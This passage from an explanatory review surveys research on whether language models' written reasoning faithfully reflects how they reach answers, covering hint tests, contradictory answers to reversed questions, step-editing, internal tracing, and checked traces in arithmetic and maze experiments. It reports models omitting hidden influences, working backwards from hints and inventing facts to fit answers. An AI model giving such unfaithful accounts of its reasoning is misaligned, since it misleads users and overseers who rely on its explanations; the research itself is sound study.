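This shows that the model can mention the hint, but a user who reads one response has only a 25 per cent chance of learning about it.

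The objection shows that Chen's 25 per cent does not mean the other 75 per cent of explanations were made up. It is less convincing as a reason to rely on those explanations, because a reader may need the missing fact as much as the ones she was given. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can exaggerate unfaithfulness but regard any notable amount of it as dangerous. They add that a high score does not prove much either. A model that mentions the hint may still leave out other influences or include steps that had no effect.

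### Contradictory answers to reversed questions

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithfulness in prompts without planted cues. They asked models whether Lota, Chile, has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, for example, and separately whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. If the areas differ, exactly one answer should be yes. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compared the release dates of two films and answered yes 25 times out of 25 to one question and 23 times out of 25 to its reverse. It gave different dates for the same film to fit its answers.

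The researchers collected ten responses to each question in 7,400 pairs. They counted a pair as unfaithful if the model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other, and if the errors matched the model's general lean towards yes or no on that type of question. Among leading models of the time, the rate of unfaithful pairs ranged from about 3 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short limit on its thinking to nearly 20 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse with a much longer limit, partly because it made up reasons for an answer where it had previously said it lacked the information.

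Arcuschin and colleagues think the models often lean towards an answer first and then find facts to support it. They acknowledge that the wording of a question may instead affect which date the model recalls. In that case, the recalled date did produce the answer, and the explanation was faithful but mistaken. They favour their own reading partly because they could detect some of this leaning inside the models before the reasoning began, but they do not claim to have settled the matter.

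The test can detect unfaithfulness only when it leads to contradictory answers. A model would pass if it answered both questions correctly from memory and then wrote out a comparison it had not used.

### Editing and resampling the steps

Another approach is to interfere with the reasoning. Yee and colleagues took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, changed a number in an essential calculation, and had the model continue from there. If the final answer was still right, the model must have recovered from the error. Sometimes it wrote that there had been a mistake and corrected it, and sometimes it continued with the right number without mentioning the error.

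Silent corrections also happen without interference. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates the third side of a triangle as 16 cm and then adds "the hypotenuse length of 13" to the other two sides. The written steps would give 5 + 12 + 16 = 33 cm, but the model gets 30 cm, so the 13 must have come from something it did not write down.

All three models that Yee and colleagues tested recovered more often from larger errors than from smaller ones. With adding 101 to a number instead of 1, GPT-4 corrected the error openly more often and silently less often. For Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, the larger error mainly increased silent corrections, a difference that counting right answers alone would not show.

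Wang and colleagues ran a cleaner version of the test. They trained small networks on sums in which every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 97. For 2 × 9 − 19, a network should write 18 − 19 and then 96, because −1 and 96 differ by 97. If someone changes the 18 to 50, a network that uses the written step will answer 31, while one that works from the original question will still answer 96. Networks learned to use the written steps when their training data had few errors in those steps, and to ignore them above a certain error rate.

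Edits to the written reasoning of large models are harder to interpret. If someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" and the model still gives 12 as the square root of 144, the step may have played no part in the original answer, or the model may have used it at first and reached the answer another way after the deletion. If the answer does change, the reason may only be that the edited text is unlike anything the model would write.

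In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measure how much a step in a model's reasoning matters without making unnatural edits. They stop the reasoning just before the step, let the model finish 50 times, and count how often it reaches its original answer. They then do the same from just after the step and take the difference. In one geometry solution, the model twice paused to look for a mistake, in very similar words. The first pause made no difference. During the second, the model found a wrong sign in the position of a point, and its chance of reaching the original answer, which was correct, rose from about 52 to 94 per cent.

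Other language models that read the solutions identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what was possible. Special training helped mainly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The graduates tested by Levy and colleagues had similar trouble with school arithmetic, so the weakness does not seem limited to human readers.

A written reasoning step may affect the answer for reasons other than its content. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which adding meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, helped models solve problems they had previously failed. The filler gave the models room for more computation. A written step could help in the same way, even if it describes something other than that computation.

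### Looking inside the model

With access to a model's weights, researchers can examine its computation directly. In the best-known case, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by following which internal patterns of activity influenced which others. According to Barez and colleagues, they found that some patterns worked like entries in a rough lookup table, such as "add something near 36 to something near 60", and others calculated. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write the 5, carry the 1, and add the tens to get 95.

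The school method is valid and gives the right answer, so the explanation works as a proof, but it doesn't fully report how the model got the answer because it leaves out the lookup. This resembles what Nisbett and Wilson found in people, since the model gave the usual explanation for an answer of this kind. But the model gave that explanation when asked afterwards, so the case does not show that a chain of thought written before an answer would be equally inaccurate.

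Lindsey and colleagues also traced a chain of thought that went wrong. They gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that gave a cosine as 0.8 and the final answer as 4. Tracing showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because that would lead to 4. A reader could have found the arithmetic error without tracing, but not the reason for it.

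Jia and colleagues examine a model's internals in less detail, using a method that needs no separate test for each kind of hint. They ask whether the chain of thought contains enough information to determine the answer, whether the question also influences the answer by a route that bypasses the chain of thought, and whether the model uses the chain of thought when it answers. One measure of use is how much the probabilities of the possible answers change when the model's access to the chain of thought is blocked. This change was smaller for Qwen3-8B than for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, although Qwen acknowledged hints far more often. A different measure, based on how sensitive the answer was to each word, ranked the models as expected.

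Jia and colleagues conclude that the blocking measure is unreliable. Acknowledging hints might also be different from relying on the written text. The researchers themselves say that a chain of thought can have one of their three properties without the others, so a model could disclose its influences well and still not need the text much.

Tracing also has limits. Barez and colleagues point out that the most detailed methods take a lot of computation and scale poorly, and that interfering with one part of a model can have unintended effects elsewhere. They add that most methods follow single tokens, while a step of reasoning may span a whole sentence. Many companies do not share their models' weights, as Nwadike and colleagues note, so outside researchers often cannot use these methods on the leading commercial models.

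## How faithfulness, valid steps and right answers relate in language models

Chains of thought in ordinary English are hard to check, because readers can disagree about what a step means and whether it follows. Some researchers have therefore trained small models to write their steps in a fixed format that a program can check. A *valid trace* is a chain of thought in which each step follows from the problem and earlier steps, according to a stated check. Researchers can then count how often valid traces and right answers occur together.

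### The manatee problem

Puduppully and colleagues used iGSM, a program that makes up school-style word problems and works out the steps needed to solve them. One of its problems, in slightly smoother English, is:

- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea. (The ileum is part of the gut.)
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
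- How many organs does a salt marsh have?

All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23, so 21 + 18 is 16 instead of 39. The correct steps are:

1. Ilea per manatee: 18.
2. Manatees per marsh: 3 + 18 = 21.
3. Salivary glands per manatee: 21.
4. Organs per manatee: 21 + 18 = 16.
5. Organs per marsh: 21 × 16 = 14.

The walruses are irrelevant. The last two quantities do not appear in the problem's statements, so the solver has to realise that a manatee's organs are its ilea and its salivary glands.

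The checker tests whether the trace defines every quantity before using it, whether each step uses exactly the quantities it should, whether the arithmetic is right, and whether the trace ends with the quantity in the question. It separately compares the answer with the correct one. A trace containing 21 × 16 = 15 fails on arithmetic. To find the organs per manatee, a trace should add the number of ilea to the number of glands. It fails if it uses the number of manatees per marsh instead of the number of glands, even though both numbers are 21.

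In this last case, the checker rejects a valid inference, because the problem says that the two numbers are equal and so one can be swapped for the other. Some traces that count as invalid may therefore still contain a good argument.

### Fewer valid traces on harder problems

The researchers trained a model with 124 million parameters, or weights, on problems of up to 15 operations, each with a valid solution. (The manatee problem has five operations.) They tested the model on 4,096 new problems at each of several levels, up to 23 operations. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the study's counts.

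| Operations | Right answers | Share of right answers with an invalid trace | Chance of a right answer if the trace is valid | Chance if it is invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 41% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 96.0% | 32% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 93.7% | 32% |

As the problems became harder, a right answer became weaker evidence that the steps were valid. Puduppully and colleagues stress this result because people often assume that a model that answers correctly must have reasoned well. But someone who wants to know whether an answer is right needs the opposite inference, from the steps to the answer, which remained much more reliable. On problems with 23 operations, learning that the steps are valid raises the chance of a right answer from 58 to about 94 per cent.

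A reader without the checker would miss many of the faults. Of the 750 invalid traces with right answers at 23 operations, 384 passed every test of grammar and arithmetic. Their faults appear only when someone compares the steps with the problem. In nearly all 384 traces, a step used the wrong quantity.

These answers were right mainly by luck. In 234 of the 377 traces with a wrong quantity, the mistake didn't change the value of the step, as in the example with 21 glands and 21 manatees. In another 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero. Occasionally an error cancelled out. In one problem about animal parks, the model got 15 for a total that should have been 6. But the answer was nine times the difference between that total and a number 5 larger, so the wrong total didn't affect it.

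Such luck is more common in iGSM than elsewhere, because there are only 23 possible numbers and multiplying any of them by zero gives zero. A program that always answered 0 would be right about 15 per cent of the time. The figure of 31.6 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how often large models reach right answers by invalid steps, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against applying their results directly to such models. But the experiment shows that the link between valid steps and right answers can weaken on harder problems, even when a model has seen only valid solutions and has no incentive to hide anything.

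### Valid traces with wrong answers

At 23 operations, 109 valid traces had wrong answers. The checker tests only which quantities a step uses, not how the step combines them, so a valid trace can still be an unsound argument.

In one problem, an anteater enclosure has 2 geckos with 6 bones each, 7 crocodiles with no bones and 1 lizard with 8 bones. The correct total is

2 × 6 + 7 × 0 + 1 × 8 = 20.

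The model gave the lizard's bones to the crocodiles and the crocodiles' to the lizard:

2 × 6 + 7 × 8 + 1 × 0 = 68,

which leaves 22 after division by 23. The step uses the right six quantities and its arithmetic is correct, so the trace passes. All 20 valid traces with wrong answers at 15 operations contain this kind of mix-up, as do 124 of the 132 at 20 operations. A stricter checker would reject them.

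The study did not measure faithfulness. The model may have multiplied the crocodiles by the lizard's bones, in which case its trace is a faithful account of how it got the wrong answer, or it may have reached 22 some other way. The checker would give the same result either way, because it uses only the text and the problem.

### Training on steps from other problems

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models with different kinds of text before the answer. For some models, they scrambled the words and numbers in the opening sentences of each solution, and for others they used the solution to an unrelated problem. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

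| Text before the answer in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid steps | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |
| No steps | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |
| Steps from another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |

The model trained on unrelated steps never wrote a valid trace, yet it answered 82 per cent of the familiar problems correctly. When asked how many bones a shark has, it wrote three sentences about canned peas, canned broth and chicken wings, and then gave the right answer, 11.

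The model that wrote no steps did slightly better on the familiar problems, with 87.6 per cent right, but most of those problems were short enough to solve without writing anything. At 20 operations it got 18.0 per cent right, little better than always answering 0, while the model trained on valid steps got 83.3 per cent. So training on valid steps made a large difference on long problems, even though the resulting traces were not always valid.

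The results with scrambled text show that a trace can help without being valid. No trace from these models passed the checker, but with 30 per cent of the sentences scrambled, the model still got three times as many 15-operation problems right as the model that wrote no steps. This may be because the rest of each solution was intact.

Another test examined what a model's written steps reveal about how it reached its answer. The paper that introduced iGSM reported that its models usually calculated only the quantities they needed, and presented this as evidence that they planned ahead. But in every training problem the question was about the last quantity in the chain of calculations. Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. In problems with 20 operations, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4 to 3.7 per cent,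 and in a version with more irrelevant sentences it rose from 1.3 to 9.6 per cent. Most of the extra steps led towards the quantity in the original question. This weakens the evidence for planning, though more than 90 per cent of the correct solutions still had no unnecessary steps.

### Searching mazes

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments on 30-by-30 mazes. The steps came from A*, a standard shortest-path algorithm. For each cell it reaches, A* adds the number of moves so far to the number it would still need if there were no walls, then explores the cell with the lowest total next. The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters to write out such a search and then a path. Their checker replayed the search and rejected any trace that went through a wall, jumped to a cell that wasn't adjacent, broke another rule of the algorithm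 or led to a different path from the one the model gave.

One model trained on 500,000 mazes solved 79.9 per cent of new mazes of the same type, and 97.7 per cent of its right answers had valid traces. A model trained on cave-like mazes with loops solved 56.2 per cent of mazes of that type, and 81.1 per cent of its right answers had valid traces.

The link between right answers and valid traces was again weaker for harder mazes. For this test the researchers trained a model on 50,000 mazes that A* solves in 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. For new mazes in that range, 87.9 per cent of the model's right answers had valid traces. The model solved only 16.2 per cent of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and 51.8 per cent of those right answers had valid traces. A trace this long has many opportunities for error, and a single error makes it invalid.

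Training on searches of unrelated mazes had a very different effect from training on unrelated arithmetic. On the first type of maze, a model trained this way solved 83.3 per cent, slightly more than the model trained on correct searches and far more than the 10.0 per cent solved by a model trained on answers alone. A separate model, trained on cave-like mazes with unrelated searches, solved 89.1 per cent of new cave-like mazes, compared with 56.2 per cent for the model trained on correct searches. Neither model trained on unrelated searches ever wrote a valid trace. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that irrelevant text might help more with unfamiliar mazes than with long arithmetic partly because the mazes had new layouts on a grid of the same size, whereas the harder arithmetic problems needed more calculations in sequence.

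Valmeekam and colleagues then trained their models further by rewarding right answers. The accuracy of the model for cave-like mazes rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of its right answers with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. The other model's accuracy rose by about ten points, and nearly all of its right answers still had valid traces. So rewarding right answers can make valid steps rarer, but it doesn't always.

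Anyone can check a path through a maze by following it, so nobody needs a valid trace to know that the path works. The researchers got similar results when they trained an existing 8-billion-parameter model on the mazes, although they note that its unknown earlier training complicates the comparison. These experiments show that a model can benefit from steps that make no sense as an argument, but they don't establish that larger models benefit from writing in English for the same reason.

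### Flawed solutions with right answers

Most evidence about larger models comes from people or other models reading solutions to mathematics problems. For *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students marked solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and three experts in turn reviewed each mark. On 146 competition problems with a definite answer, the models gave 117 right answers, but only 58 of them (49.6 per cent) had sound reasoning. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the models gave 13 right answers, none with sound reasoning.

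The markers judged none of the reasoning behind the 29 wrong answers to be sound, as the definition of soundness requires. They also counted guesses from a pattern as flawed. A formula that works for several small cases may be quite likely to hold in general, so a solution that stops there can give good reason to believe the answer without proving it. The rate of 49.6 per cent is therefore the rate of near-proofs, a demanding standard.

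*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the flaws in solutions that reach right answers into six types. The solutions came from a 4-billion-parameter model rewarded only for right answers.

| Type of flaw | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring a condition | Dividing by *x* without checking that it isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 | 22 |
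| Generalising from a few cases | Testing *n* = 1, 2 and 3 and concluding that a rule always holds | 21 |
| Miracle step | Suddenly writing the right value after a confused derivation | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Getting −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the size of the number | 15 |

The researchers suspected that the model already had access to the answer when it wrote a miracle step. They had it answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right one was among them for 83 per cent of the problems where the model's solution had miracle steps and 63 per cent of those where it had other flaws. Memorised answers would explain this, but the researchers admit that the evidence is only a correlation. If they are right, the solutions with miracle steps are unfaithful as well as invalid, because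 the answer did not come from the steps.

The researchers also tested stronger models on 32 questions. GPT-5 used flawed reasoning for 4 of its 29 right answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 8 of 27, Claude Sonnet 4 for 11 of 26 and o4-mini for 12 of 25. They chose questions for which the smaller model had reached every right answer by flawed reasoning, so these rates are not typical. The results show only that these stronger 2025 models could also reach right answers by flawed reasoning.

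*Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) had Claude judge a larger sample of 2,000 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Claude found flawed reasoning in 26.28 per cent of the solutions with right answers. In one training problem, four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and may be too heavy or too light. The task is to find it in as few weighings as possible. The solution first weighs the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. The two sides should weigh 3 and 8 grams, so seeing the second side go down doesn't help identify the counterfeit. The final answer of two weighings is still right. One plan that works is to weigh 1 and 2 against 3, and then 2 and 3 against 5.

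Changing what developers reward can reduce such flaws. Mang and colleagues trained another copy of their model by scoring its whole solution against a marking scheme for each problem. On one set of competition problems, this copy found at least one sound solution in 1,024 attempts for 62.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 26.7 per cent for the copy rewarded only for right answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the solutions, and its verdicts agreed well with those of human experts. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, though irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions became more detailed. How often right answers come with valid steps depends partly on training, so rates for one model cannot be assumed to hold for another.

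### Errors the answer does not depend on

A long chain of thought often contains false starts, but if the model notices and corrects them, the text may still contain a valid argument for the answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) distinguishes chains of thought that contain an error from those that lack a valid argument. Among 237 chains of thought, 24 had a right answer and an error in the reasoning, but only two of those 24 lacked a valid argument for the answer. In one of the two, the model had to count how many values in a physics problem lie below 14, and it reached the right count through a faulty argument.

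*ReasoningFlow* (2026) traces which steps lead to the final answer. It reports that in most of the reasoning models it examined, the majority of wrong steps did not lead to that answer. This varied with the task. On multiple-choice science questions, for example, a model could write down a molecule incorrectly and still choose the right option.

Errors are nonetheless more common when the answer is wrong. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) used several models to look for defects in solutions by nemotron-3-super, which got 80 per cent of the problems in a 2026 mathematics competition right. Solutions with right answers had an average of 0.99 defects, 0.17 of them fatal to the argument, while those with wrong answers had an average of 4.86, 2.31 of them fatal. One minor mistake is therefore weak evidence against an answer, and a fatal one is much stronger evidence.

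Reported rates range from two flawed arguments in 237 texts to half of all right answers because the studies used different models and problems, but also different standards. A count of texts with *any* wrong step will be much higher than a count of texts with no valid argument. One sound argument is enough for someone who wants to know whether the answer is right, but someone who plans to reuse the individual steps, for instance in teaching or debugging, needs all of them to be right, as Nwadike and colleagues point out.

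### Valid steps that leave out the real influence

Few of these studies examine faithfulness and validity together. Richards, Sanz-Cruzado Puig and Mccreadie did so in *Correct but Incomplete* by giving models the right answer to a question, presented as the user's guess. They tested six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and collected 180 cases in which the model was wrong without the guess and right with it. Depending on the model, 90 to 100 per cent of the explanations did not mention the guess.

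One of the researchers then checked whether these explanations were logically valid. Going by their percentages, about half of the explanations that left out the guess (87 of 173) gave a valid derivation of the answer. Like Cleo's story about the opening days and the calendar, these valid explanations left out where the answer came from but could still support it.

This experiment shows that valid steps and a right answer do not guarantee a faithful account. Richards and colleagues do not claim to know how often this happens with ordinary questions, where nobody has planted the influence. Their models were small and the questions fairly easy.

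### Unfaithfulness, uncertainty and wrong answers

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, propose a way to measure unfaithfulness without planting a hint. They first have a strong model identify which earlier steps each step needs for support. In the triangle solution, for example, the final answer of 30 cm needs only the sum 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. They then calculate how the probabilities of the words in a step change when the model can see less of what came before:

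- *D*₁ is the change when they hide everything except the question and the supporting steps.
- *D*₂ is the further change when they hide the supporting steps as well.

The unfaithfulness score is

*D*₁ / (*D*₁ + *D*₂).

If *D*₁ is 0.1 and *D*₂ is 1.9, the score is 5 per cent, so the model relied mostly on the steps that logically support the answer. A high score means it relied heavily on other parts of the text. The researchers calculate one score for the answer and another for the whole solution.

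To test the measure, the researchers told a model that an expert agreed with its earlier answer and instructed it not to mention this. On one set of mathematics problems, the average score for the answer rose from 3.14 to 5.01 per cent. When they secretly gave the model an outline of the solution instead, the score for the whole text rose from 17.65 to 18.92 per cent. The measure therefore responds to hidden influences, though sometimes only slightly.

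The ratio between *D*₁ and *D*₂ would also reveal little if a model took its answer straight from memory and ignored everything it had written. Hiding the steps would then change almost nothing, so both values would be close to zero.

Liu and colleagues applied the measure to five models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and one set of questions that require several facts. Answers with higher unfaithfulness scores were consistently less certain, meaning the model spread its probability over more possible words. The correlation between unfaithfulness and uncertainty ranged from 0.33 to 0.80. The score for the whole solution was not clearly related to the answer's certainty.

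Neither score was consistently related to whether the answer was right. For the largest model, the researchers compared the scores of wrong and right answers using Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one, minus the chance that it scores lower.

| Questions | Score for the answer | Score for the whole solution |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | −0.124 | 0.188 |
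| Omni-MATH-2 | −0.121 | 0.147 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.253 | −0.181 |

A value of −0.124 means that, ignoring ties, the wrong answer has the higher unfaithfulness score about 44 per cent of the time. On the third set, the figure is about 63 per cent. A low score is therefore weak evidence about whether an answer is right, and whether it counts for or against the answer depends on the questions.

One part of the measure, *D*₂, did better. In the largest model, wrong answers tended to have a higher *D*₂, meaning that they depended *more* on the steps that supported them. This may be because the model could already predict the right answers to easy questions without those steps. The pattern was weaker in the other models.

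The researchers also tried to make a 4-billion-parameter model more faithful by training it on its own right answers. They removed steps that did not lead to the answer and encouraged each step to depend on its supporting steps. On the MATH problems, the unfaithfulness score for the whole solution was 18.25 per cent, compared with 19.77 per cent after ordinary training on right answers. Accuracy was 78.8 per cent, compared with 78.2 per cent. The change in unfaithfulness was too small to show how a large reduction would affect accuracy.

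All these scores depend on another model's judgement of which steps support which. Three models largely agreed on this for the MATH problems, but they could share the same mistakes. The results also cover only models of up to 30 billion parameters and questions with known answers, so it is still unknown whether unfaithfulness is a better warning of error in the largest models.
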